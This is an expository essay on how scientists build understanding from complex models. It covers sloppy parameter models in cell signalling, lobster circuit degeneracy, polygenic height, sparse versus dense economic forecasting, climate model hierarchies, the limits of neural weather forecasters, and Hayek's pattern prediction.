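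The parameters of a sloppy model can still be measurable, as *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) points out. Sloppiness concerns the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, whereas the precision of a measurement depends on how large the eigenvalues are. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (2021), Quinn, Abbott and colleagues give the example of the standard model of the universe, which is sloppy even though measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang are precise enough to fix all its parameters. Quinn and colleagues also cite work showing that experiments could in principle determine every parameter in Brown's model, though it would take a great many.

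Another weakness of the eigenvalues is that they change with the units, such as when a rate is expressed per minute instead of per second. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how widely the predictions themselves can vary in each direction, and Quinn and colleagues report a similar spread using this measure.

Some parameter combinations affect a model's predictions far more than others, and *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) traces much of this spread to smoothness. If a predicted curve changes smoothly over time, its values at a few moments nearly determine the values in between, however many parameters the model has. The paper therefore compares a sloppy model to a method of filling the gaps between observations. This makes the result somewhat less impressive, because the few combinations that matter, called stiff,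 may partly reflect how simple the measured behaviour is. A combination that hardly matters for one set of experiments may also matter a lot for a very different one.

### From 48 parameters to 12

If most parameter combinations don't matter, it should be possible to remove them. Transtrum and Qiu (2014), in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*, did this with Brown's model. They found the sloppiest combination and kept changing it in the direction that altered the predictions least, until some parameters approached zero or infinity. They then derived the equations for that limit, which have one fewer parameter, and refitted the simpler model to the original's behaviour. Then they repeated the procedure.

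One such limit concerns an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction. The speed is often

k[A][B] / (K + [A])

where [A] and [B] are the amounts of two proteins. If K is much larger than [A], this is nearly the same as (k/K)[A][B]. Two parameters have become one, their ratio. The limit also has a physical meaning: there is never enough of A to keep the enzyme fully busy.

Transtrum and Qiu reduced the model from 48 parameters to 12, and from 15 independent equations to six. (Transtrum and colleagues count 29 equations in the original, probably because some follow from others.) The small model fits the same data and makes the same predictions as the large one. It is no longer sloppy, so every remaining parameter has an effect that experiments can detect.

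One of the 12 parameters replaces a chain of reactions in which a protein called C3G acts on ERK through three others. It is a combination of seven original parameters:

φ = (k₁ K₂ k₃ K₄) / (k₅ K₆ k₇)

Each k is the speed of a reaction, and each K describes how easily an enzyme becomes saturated. All seven matter, but only through φ. A mutation that doubles k₁ would have the same effect as one that halves k₅, and a cell with both k₁ and k₅ doubled would behave normally in this respect. These results also follow from the large model, but they would have been hard to see there.

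This is among the best examples of researchers extracting a compact description from a complicated model. A person could learn six equations and 12 parameters and use them to think about a drug. But Transtrum and Qiu had to start from the larger model, which already left out a great deal. They mention a more comprehensive model of the same system that has 322 chemical species.

How many parameters a reduced model needs also depends on what it has to reproduce. In *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015), versions of the signalling model with 18, 12 or 6 parameters are enough to reproduce different behaviours. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* reports that the largest eigenvalue is more than 10^16 times the smallest in the full model, but less than 10,000 times the smallest in the 18-parameter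 version.

### One stomach rhythm from many circuits

In a sloppy model, very different parameter values can produce nearly the same behaviour. Biologists call this degeneracy when it occurs in a living system, where the arrangement of the parts may differ too. A well-studied case is the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of neurons produces to move part of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in turn, first the pacemaker, then LP, then PY, in a cycle of about a second and a half.

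Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with one model neuron of each kind and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. The number of possible circuits is

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

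and they simulated all of them.

About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 were within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

The working circuits differed greatly. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was weak in 99.9 per cent of the working circuits, as it is in real animals.

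A stricter definition of the rhythm didn't change the result much. Prinz and colleagues picked one working circuit and found 633 others that matched it to within 10 per cent on all 15 features. Across these circuits, the strengths of most synapses still covered their full range. A more recent simulation, in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, gave a similar result. Its circuits all fired in the same pattern, but seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

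Still, nearly 98 per cent of the 20 million circuits failed, so the combination of settings matters. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY through one fast and one slow synapse each, and each of these neurons fires as it recovers. LP has to recover first, so in the working circuits the pacemaker's fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and its slow one weak, while its slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. Experiments on real animals suggest the same arrangement. This arrangement explains the order of firing in a few sentences, without specifying the exact strength of any synapse.

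The 2.2 per cent depends on which neurons and connection strengths Prinz and colleagues chose to try, so it is a poor guide to how common working circuits would be in nature. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, neurons of the same type in different real crabs can differ two- to sixfold in how strongly they express the genes for ion channels, the pores that carry current in and out of a cell. Expression of one of these genes varied three- to fourfold between animals but was nearly the same in the two matching neurons within each animal.

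The variation also follows rules. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* reports that in crab neurons, the mRNA levels of certain pairs of ion channel genes are correlated, and that each type of neuron may have its own set of pairs. The cells may adjust one channel to make up for another, which would let individual levels vary while some relation between them stays nearly fixed.

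Averaging measurements across animals can therefore produce a model that doesn't work. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two currents multiply to about 16. One healthy animal has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The average strengths are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model built from them would fail even though every measurement was correct. Taking the first current from one animal and the second from the other would also fail, because the product would be either 4 or 64. In 2002 Golowasch, Marder and two colleagues described such a failure of averaging in a model of a single neuron.

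*Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila* quotes Marder's advice "to measure as many system components as possible within an individual", but this is hard to do in a small animal.

Individuals that behave alike can also respond differently to the same disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these hidden differences cryptic, and gives the example of injecting current into one neuron to reveal how strongly it connects to the others. A lesion might therefore stop the rhythm in one lobster and hardly affect it in another, and both results would be correct.

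### The many causes of height

Geneticists usually have no model of how a trait develops, so they look for its causes by comparing people. A genome-wide association study of height, for example, tests, at many places where people's DNA commonly differs, whether people with one variant are taller on average than people with another. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that many small genetic effects could add up to smooth variation in a trait, but as *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts, for most of the twentieth century nobody knew how many such effects a trait had.

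The number of genetic variants linked to height has kept growing as studies have become larger. The table's first row comes from *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, its second from *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine*, and its third from Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*. Variance measures how much people differ in height.

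| People studied | Variants or regions linked to height | Share of the variance in height they explain |
|---|---|---|
| over 180,000 | 180 | about 10% |
| over 700,000 | about 3,290 | 24% |
| 5.4 million | 12,111 | about 40% |

The 40 per cent applies to people of European ancestry, who made up most of the sample. In other groups the same variants explain only about 10 to 20 per cent. Twin studies put the total genetic share at around 80 per cent, so much of it must come from other sources, probably including many rare variants. But Yengo and colleagues' list accounts for nearly all that common variants can explain in people of European ancestry.

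Together, the 12,111 variants explain 40 per cent of the variance in height. On average, each explains about 0.003 per cent, which corresponds to a difference in height of roughly half a millimetre. The variants are also spread widely across the genome. According to *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome seem to contribute something.

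Many genes affect height, yet most of them have no obvious connection with growth. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard suggested an explanation called the omnigenic model. In this model, a trait has a limited number of core genes, which affect it directly. But the genes in a cell regulate one another through a dense network, so nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue slightly affects some core gene.

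In the argument that *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* summarises, these peripheral genes outnumber the core genes by at least 100 to one. Suppose each core gene explains 50 times as much variance as each peripheral gene. With 100 peripheral genes for every core gene, the peripheral genes together still explain twice as much as the core genes.

*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a later paper from the group behind the omnigenic model, examined traits that should be simpler than diseases, which may have many causes because they involve several organs and processes. One of these traits was the level of urate, a waste product in the blood. The study found core genes in known biochemical pathways, but even urate also had a very large number of small genetic influences. This supports the omnigenic model's picture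 of a few direct causes and many indirect ones, although it doesn't prove that the indirect ones act through gene regulation.

Some geneticists were unimpressed. One, interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease*, said the field had long known that common diseases involve a great many genes, and that the important question is where to intervene. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart disease, even though genetic variation in both is spread over many genes. A drug can change one protein much more than common variants do, so a process can be a good target for treatment even if it explains little of the natural variation between people.

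### Few or many predictors in economics

Economists have a similar disagreement about forecasting. They may have more than a hundred possible predictors, and the usual model multiplies each one by a coefficient and adds up the results. A sparse model sets most coefficients to zero, while a dense one gives nearly every predictor some weight. Many economists prefer sparse models because they are easier to interpret. A popular method called the lasso produces them automatically, but anyone who uses only the lasso will get a fairly short list of predictors even if many more matter.

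In *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021), Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri used data to estimate how many predictors matter. They started with a "spike-and-slab" prior, a statement of which coefficients are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Under this prior, each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q (the spike) and otherwise comes from a bell curve centred on zero (the slab). They then used the data to estimate which values of q are plausible. If q is close to 0, only a few predictors contribute, and if it is close to 1, nearly all of them do.

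They applied this to six data sets, two each from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Only one clearly favoured a small set of predictors. In the other five, the plausible models often included many predictors.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier version of the paper by reproducing its model and varying the prior, which is the distribution assumed for the coefficients. They found that the apparent amount of sparsity depended on the prior. A bell curve, for example, seldom produces a few very large values among many small ones, so it may not suit data in which a few predictors have large effects and the rest have tiny ones. They concluded that sparsity might not be an illusion after all.

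Their criticism seems fair, but it doesn't show that economies are sparse. If a reasonable change of prior changes the conclusion, the data are too weak to settle the question. This is likely when predictors overlap. The unemployment rate and the number of people claiming benefits move closely together, so a model can use either one, or half of each, and forecast almost equally well.

Later work also suggests that there is no general answer. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs: Sparse or dense? It depends!* (2022) divides the coefficients into groups and gives each group its own probability of inclusion. It finds that sparse models forecast better for some quantities and periods, and dense models for others.

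### Few variables, or few combinations

The findings about cells, height and forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the physicists count combinations of parameters, while the geneticists and economists count original variables. A system can depend on very few combinations even though almost every variable contributes to them.

Transtrum and Qiu's parameter φ shows this exactly. Suppose a population of cells differ in the seven original parameters that make up φ, and that each parameter varies independently by about the same percentage. Since φ is a product and quotient of the seven, its logarithm is a sum:

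log φ = log k₁ + log K₂ + log k₃ + log K₄ − log k₅ − log K₆ − log k₇

Each parameter then explains one-seventh of the variance in log φ. A geneticist who studied these cells would correctly report seven causes of equal size, and a modeller would correctly report that a single number controls the behaviour. Gutenkunst and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale, since the few stiff combinations in their models involved almost all the parameters.

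Economic forecasts may work this way too. Suppose 100 indicators each equal the overall state of the economy plus independent noise of the same variance. The best summary is their average, which has a hundredth of the noise variance of a single indicator. A sparse model that used five indicators would have a fifth. So the dense model, which averages all 100, forecasts better and is also easy to explain.

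The few combinations that matter must also be simple to describe. Yengo and colleagues' results let us predict a person's height from a single weighted sum of 12,111 variants. Writing down that one combination takes 12,111 weights, which follow no rule that anyone could remember. Any single number that a system produces is one combination of everything that affects it, so counting combinations alone makes every system look simple.

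A short explanation must use only a few combinations, and each must have a short description. The average of 100 indicators has a short description because all the weights are equal, and the parameter φ has one because its seven parts belong to successive steps in one chain of reactions. The eigenvectors of a sloppy model generally have no short description. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that these often mixed many different parameters in no obvious pattern and might be of little use for simplifying the model. Transtrum and Qiu's method was valuable because it turned such mixtures into ratios and products with a physical meaning.

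The description also has to hold under the conditions people care about. The weighted sum for height does not carry over from Europeans to other populations, partly because many of the 12,111 variants are only markers for nearby variants that affect height, and markers differ between populations.

Interpretability researchers look for both kinds of simplicity. Some train networks with most of the weights at zero, so that each output depends on few units. Others use sparse autoencoders to find a description with few active features, though each feature may combine thousands of weights, like the score for height. A label such as "legal language" can replace all those numbers, but only if it correctly predicts when the feature will be active.

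A short account of height may explain how people grow without predicting well how tall they will be. If the omnigenic model is right, biologists could one day describe how a limited set of core genes controls bone growth, in an account simple enough for a student to learn. It would predict a particular child's height poorly, because it would leave out most of the thousands of small influences on those genes.

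## Climate science: full simulation alongside simpler models

As with height, an account of the climate that people can keep in mind is different from one that predicts in detail, and climate scientists use both. A model hierarchy is a set of models of one system, from very simple to very detailed, that researchers use to explain and check one another. In climate science, the hierarchy runs from a single equation to programs with several million lines of code.

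### How a general circulation model works

The largest climate programs are general circulation models, or GCMs. A GCM divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, often about 100 kilometres across. Each box of air has its own temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. The program uses the laws of fluid motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes. It updates every box, then repeats the calculation until it has simulated a century or more. Weather forecasters use the same kind of program with smaller boxes. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) point out in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* that a GCM, even with millions of lines of code, only approximates the climate.

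Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so the program can't simulate them directly. It estimates their combined effect from the averages for the box, using a formula called a parameterisation. Hilding Sundqvist devised a simple one in the 1980s for the share of a box that cloud covers:

cloud cover = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))

Here h is the average relative humidity of the box and h₀ is the humidity at which cloud first appears. If h is 0.95 and h₀ is 0.8, cloud covers half the box. If h₀ is 0.85, it covers 42 per cent. There is no single correct value for h₀, because it depends on how unevenly moisture is spread within the box. Modellers therefore tune such numbers, adjusting them until the simulated climate looks right. They usually check, for example, that the simulated planet loses heat about as fast as it gains it when its climate is steady.

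Tuning can hide mistakes. If a model has too few clouds but makes them too bright, it may reflect the right amount of sunlight today and the wrong amount in a warmer world. O'Loughlin (2023) reports in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that until fairly recently modellers rarely discussed how they tuned their models, and that much of that knowledge stays with the group that built each model.

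### Held's case for simpler models

In his 2005 paper *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, climate scientist Isaac Held argued that although general circulation models (GCMs) were improving, nobody understood them well as systems in their own right. He wrote that people understand a complex system mainly by relating it to simpler ones.

Held envied biologists because evolution has given them simpler organisms to study, such as bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and much of what they learn from these also applies to more complex ones. Biologists have also concentrated on a few species. Held wrote that progress would have been far slower if every molecular biologist had picked a favourite insect to study. Climate scientists cannot use other planets in the same way because there are too few of them and they are too peculiar, so they have to build their own simple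 climate models and then persuade colleagues to study the same ones.

His remedy was a hierarchy of models, each only as elaborate as needed to capture one source of complexity. Stephen Schneider had proposed a related rule in 1979, that modelers should make no more than one change to a model at a time if they want to learn about cause and effect. O'Loughlin quotes this rule as a possible "first law of climate modeling."

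Held also had a practical reason for using simpler models. Modellers can test a GCM's clear-sky radiation calculations separately against much more detailed ones. They had no agreed way to test its treatment of the rising moist air that makes thunderstorms, so they improved that part by tinkering. Modellers who know which features of a storm scheme put the tropical rain in the wrong place can tinker less randomly.

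The comparison with biology slightly overstates biology's success. The roundworm is one of the most studied animals, yet its wiring still predicts its neurons' responses poorly. Climate modellers can also remove all the clouds or mountains from a simulated planet and leave the rest unchanged, an advantage that Held didn't stress.

Held's advice has been only partly followed. *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies* (Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson, 2024) argues that research money still goes mainly to larger and more detailed GCMs.

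### One equation for global warming

The simplest model in the hierarchy treats the whole planet as one object with one temperature:

C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming since the planet was last in balance, in degrees Celsius. F is the forcing, the extra heat that a change such as added carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre. λ is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. C is the heat capacity, mostly that of the upper ocean. The planet warms as long as F is larger than λT. Warming stops when the two are equal, so dT/dt is zero and

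T = F/λ

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published its current values in 2021. Doubling carbon dioxide gives F = 3.93. The table lists the components of λ.

| What happens as the planet warms | Change in heat loss (watts per square metre per degree) |
|---|---|
| Warmer surface and air radiate more | +3.22 |
| Air holds more water vapour, and temperature falls less steeply with height | −1.30 |
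| Clouds change | −0.42 |
| Snow and ice shrink | −0.35 |
| Other changes, such as in vegetation | +0.01 |
| Total (λ) | 1.16 |

If only the first row applied, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.93/3.22, or 1.2 degrees. With all the rows, the warming would be 3.93/1.16, or 3.4 degrees. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4, because it also considered past climates and the warming observed so far.

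The equation shows why uncertainty about clouds makes warming so hard to estimate. The IPCC thought it very likely that the cloud entry lies between +0.10 and −0.94. With the other rows fixed, the first value gives 2.3 degrees of warming and the second 6.1. The range stretches further at the high end because λ is in the denominator, so each equal cut in heat loss adds more warming than the last.

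But the equation doesn't determine λ, so researchers have to estimate it from more detailed models or from observations. The equation also doesn't predict rainfall or conditions in any particular place.

### A column of air, two boxes and bare planets

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated much of λ from physics, using one column of air to stand for the whole atmosphere. Radiation heats and cools each layer of the column. Wherever the temperature would fall too steeply with height, the model mixes the air, as rising air does in reality. They assumed relative humidity stays the same, so warmer air contains more water vapour, a greenhouse gas.

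In Manabe and Wetherald's model of a single column of air, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2.4 degrees. When they held the amount of water vapour fixed, the surface warmed by only 1.3 degrees. The increase in water vapour therefore nearly doubled the warming, and the model is simple enough for a reader to follow why. The model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, would cool, because extra carbon dioxide there radiates more heat to space, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed it. The stratosphere has since cooled, though partly because of ozone loss. The model has no winds, seasons or ice, and Manabe and Wetherald had to specify its clouds in advance.

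The single equation also gets the timing wrong. With a realistic C for the upper ocean, about two-thirds of the warming would arrive within seven years or so. In a GCM much of it takes centuries, because the deep ocean keeps drawing heat down. A two-box model adds a deep ocean with temperature T_d:

C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T_d)

C_d dT_d/dt = γ(T − T_d)

where γ is how readily heat passes between the boxes. Before the deep ocean has warmed much, T_d is close to zero and the surface settles near F/(λ + γ). In 2013 Olivier Geoffroy and colleagues fitted these equations to 16 GCMs and got average values of about 1.1 for λ and 0.7 for γ. The surface therefore reaches about 60 per cent of its final warming fairly quickly, since 1.1/1.8 is about 0.6, and the deep ocean delays the rest.

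With a few numbers fitted to each GCM, the two-box model closely reproduces that GCM's global temperature, including in simulations that weren't used for the fit. It is a compact description of one output of a very large program. It is less accurate when the pattern of warming changes, because λ depends partly on which parts of the ocean warm first. Since its numbers come from the GCM, it also reproduces the GCM's errors.

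Idealised planets sit higher up the hierarchy. They have weather but hardly any geography, and they cannot forecast rain in a real place such as Kenya. Held's example, built by Dargan Frierson and colleagues, is a rotating sphere with the same surface everywhere. It has water vapour and rain but no clouds, and its vapour has no effect on radiation. This isolates the effect of the heat that vapour releases as it condenses. The researchers ran the model with three schemes for rising moist air, and the tropical rain belt looked quite different each time. With so little else in the model, only the scheme could have caused the differences. Held had spent years studying model planets with no water, which are useful for learning how the mid-latitude winds and storms maintain each other.

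### How the early projections have held up

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly, so the researchers also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. On that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, overshot the warming by about half, mainly because it assumed more methane and ozone-destroying gases than the world emitted, which made F too high.

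This is a strong record for a system nobody can explain in full, and some of the 17 projections came from very simple models. But it covers only the global average temperature. People plan harbours and reservoirs around regional forecasts, and most GCMs failed to reproduce the cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean from about 1980 to 2020.

### Can anyone trace an error to its source?

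Large simulations would be easier to trust if modellers could trace each mistake to the part that causes it. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that this is extremely difficult or even impossible. A GCM consists of modules for clouds, ocean, land and so on, but the modules interact at every step, so modellers can't attribute separate parts of the output to separate modules. Programmers also add kludges, makeshift pieces of code that work only because of what the rest of the program happens to do, and later code comes to depend on them. Lenhard and Winsberg cited as evidence projects that compared many GCMs but explained few of the differences between them.

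O'Loughlin replies that those projects are poor evidence about any single model. The one that began in 1989 involved 31 groups. Their models differed in dozens of ways at once, and each group knew only its own model. The comparison broke Schneider's rule so thoroughly that it would have been hard to interpret even if every model had been simple.

Some of the participants did trace errors. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry in 15 models, and found that in some of them the heat would flow the wrong way across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the models' clouds, and when they replaced the cloud effects with observed ones, the heat flowed the right way.

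O'Loughlin also objects that Lenhard and Winsberg never make clear what would count as success. They ask for "the extent to which" each module contributes to an error, but if two modules interact, there may be no such figure. When a multiplication gives the wrong product because both numbers are wrong, nobody can say what percentage of the error belongs to each, though a modeller can still find out which number to correct.

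### The models that ran too hot

The GCMs that modelling groups prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report, known as CMIP6, posed a harder test. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined 27 of them. The models projected between 1.8 and 5.6 degrees of eventual warming for doubled carbon dioxide, and ten exceeded 4.5 degrees, the top of the range that the IPCC had called likely in 2013.

The researchers split each model's λ into contributions like those in the table above. The values were higher mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thinned or shrank more as the simulated planet warmed, letting in more sunlight. One likely cause is that older models had too much ice in these clouds. Warming turns ice into liquid droplets, which reflect more light, so the clouds in older models brightened strongly and limited the warming. In many newer models the clouds start with more liquid, as real clouds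 do, so they have less ice to convert and brighten less.

One of the hot models came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. O'Loughlin reports that its developers found that new emissions data made the simulated surface too warm. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the parts that produce clouds. The finished model still had a sensitivity above 5 degrees. Jiang Zhu and colleagues then used it to simulate the last ice age. The simulated climate was about 11 degrees colder than the preindustrial one, whereas evidence from sediments and ice suggests a difference of about 6. By swapping cloud schemes, they traced the error to a limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud and a time step that was too long. With both corrected, the sensitivity fell to about 4 degrees and the model still reproduced the warming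 of the twentieth century.

The limit on ice crystals is the sort of kludge that Lenhard and Winsberg had in mind, and people found it by changing one thing at a time. So the strong form of their claim is wrong, but a weaker form holds, because correcting one error can expose another. Johannes Mülmenstädt and colleagues showed in 2021 that clouds in a climate model rained too easily, and that correcting this nearly tripled a cooling effect from longer-lasting clouds. The old excess of ice may have been hiding that error. If so, making the clouds more realistic in one respect made the forecast worse, and studying the ice alone would not have revealed why.

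In its 2021 report, the IPCC corrected for the hot models without waiting for them to be repaired. Earlier reports had relied heavily on the spread of GCM results, but this one estimated climate sensitivity from physical understanding of each feedback, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. The IPCC then used simple models as a check on the complicated ones, by putting that estimate into a two-box model and combining the results with GCM projections that it had adjusted to fit recent warming.

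### Weather forecasts without stated physics

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based weather forecasts on many standard measures. Most of them contain no equations of motion. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. They still depend on physics indirectly, because ERA5 relies on a physics-based model to fill in between observations.

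In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether one such network, Pangu-Weather, had learned anything like the physics. They gave it an average winter or summer atmosphere, smoother than on any real day, and subtracted the network's own drift at each step so that the atmosphere stayed constant. When they then added a disturbance in one place, it spread at realistic speeds. They had expected the whole globe to respond at once, since nothing in the training prevented it.

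In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure in one region of a weather model and left the air still. Air began to flow towards the low pressure, then turned until, after six hours, it was blowing nearly around it, as the Earth's rotation requires. In another, they added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not develop, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. A storm that had rapidly grown died away when they removed all the moisture from the air.

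These are the kinds of lesions and stimulations neuroscientists use, but the experimenters knew from theory what should happen in each case. They learned a good deal about the network without examining its weights. However, they judged the results mostly by eye and didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

Pangu-Weather fails a different test because it doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast at first, in thunderstorms, and spread until they affect weather everywhere after about two weeks. This sets a limit on forecasting that better instruments can't remove. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig found that tiny disturbances grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. They tested several other networks in *Can AI-based weather prediction models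 simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. A few showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise.

Newer networks produce many different forecasts from the same starting point to show the range of possible weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models on one start date in June 2021. These models, too, reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly, and the three without built-in physics also moved energy between large and small scales incorrectly.

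A network can evidently forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) say they think both results have the same cause. They used a toy atmosphere with known equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When networks were given all the variables at every time step, their errors grew quickly, much as they do in the toy atmosphere, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

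ERA5 is coarse-grained in the same way, since it leaves out individual thunderstorms. On this account, a network trained on it learns how small-scale weather affects large-scale weather on average, without the errors that small-scale weather passes to larger scales. The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct earlier weather for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards, even though reversing the weather should be practically impossible.

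The toy system gives the best evidence for this explanation, because the networks differed only in their data. The researchers also found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lasted 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2 days with one-hour steps. That result is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version runs 24 times as often and its mistakes have more chances to build up.

### Weather more extreme than the training data

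Physical laws apply to storms of any strength, but a network may learn only how storms of the strengths in its training data behave. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the network FourCastNet on ERA5 after removing every moment with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above. They then tested its forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms.

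The network failed to predict the strength of any of the storms. A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens, and the lowest pressure left in the tropical training data was 988 hectopascals. The real storms went below 970, but the forecasts barely fell to 980. When the researchers started the network from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Another version, trained after the researchers removed the same amount of ordinary weather instead, did nearly as well as one trained on everything, so the failure wasn't caused by having less data. The usual global scores were almost the same for all three versions and didn't reveal the problem.

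The network did better when researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean. For instance, after training on strong storms in the Atlantic, it could partly forecast them in the western Pacific. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics didn't help, presumably because they work differently. Even the version trained on all the data broke a basic rule, though it forecast the storms' strength fairly well. Near the centre of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure should balance the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation, and in its forecasts it didn't.

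Early in 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that several networks also underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that the error grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Researchers disputed what this meant in two studies in October. The networks had been trained to minimise their average squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, such a network forecasts 35. Someone who checks only the days that reached 40 will find every forecast too low, although nothing is wrong with the network.

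Networks that forecast a range of outcomes allow a fairer comparison. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two such networks against Europe's leading physics-based system on the weather of 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for a network called WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction brought the physics-based system's figure down to a similar level, so much of the gap came from a bias that forecasters know how to remove. The networks still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

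Wessel and colleagues counted a record as anything above the maximum for 1979 to 2017. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, used records up to 2021, which covers the training period of all four networks they tested. The networks beat the physics-based system on heat and cold at almost every forecast range. Their lead grew with the margin by which a record was broken for heat, but shrank for wind. Forecasts of tropical cyclones show a similar weakness. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 (under its research name, FGN) predicted the position of about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based system, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds.

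The findings about heat and cyclones are compatible. A temperature that sets a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network can forecast it by applying what it learned from other places, much as FourCastNet applied what it learned in one ocean to another. The storms FourCastNet failed on were stronger than any in its training data for the tropics. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with the newer networks, and their good results on local records don't show how well they would forecast such storms.

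A world with doubled carbon dioxide is even further from the training data, because no archive of weather observations contains one. Manabe and Wetherald could calculate its temperature in 1967 because their model of a single column of air included the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat.

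## Predicting the effect of an intervention without a full model

Economists have no theory as dependable as the physics of radiation for predicting what people will do under an untried policy. Governments still have to set taxes, interest rates and school budgets without a complete account of the economy, so economists have looked for ways to predict the effect of one change while leaving most of the system unexplained.

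### Patterns without details

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that economists were promising more precision than their subject allows. He had set out the reasons ten years earlier in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*. Unlike the pressure of a gas, a market outcome depends on how particular people are connected and on what each person knows. A farmer knows that her well is running dry, and a shopkeeper knows that his customers no longer want pears. Such facts affect prices, but no observer could collect them all.

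Hayek concluded that economists can usually predict only a pattern, meaning some general features of what will happen. He compared this to watching a ball game between evenly matched players. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what sort of moves to expect. To predict the winner, the spectator would also need to know the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles from moment to moment.

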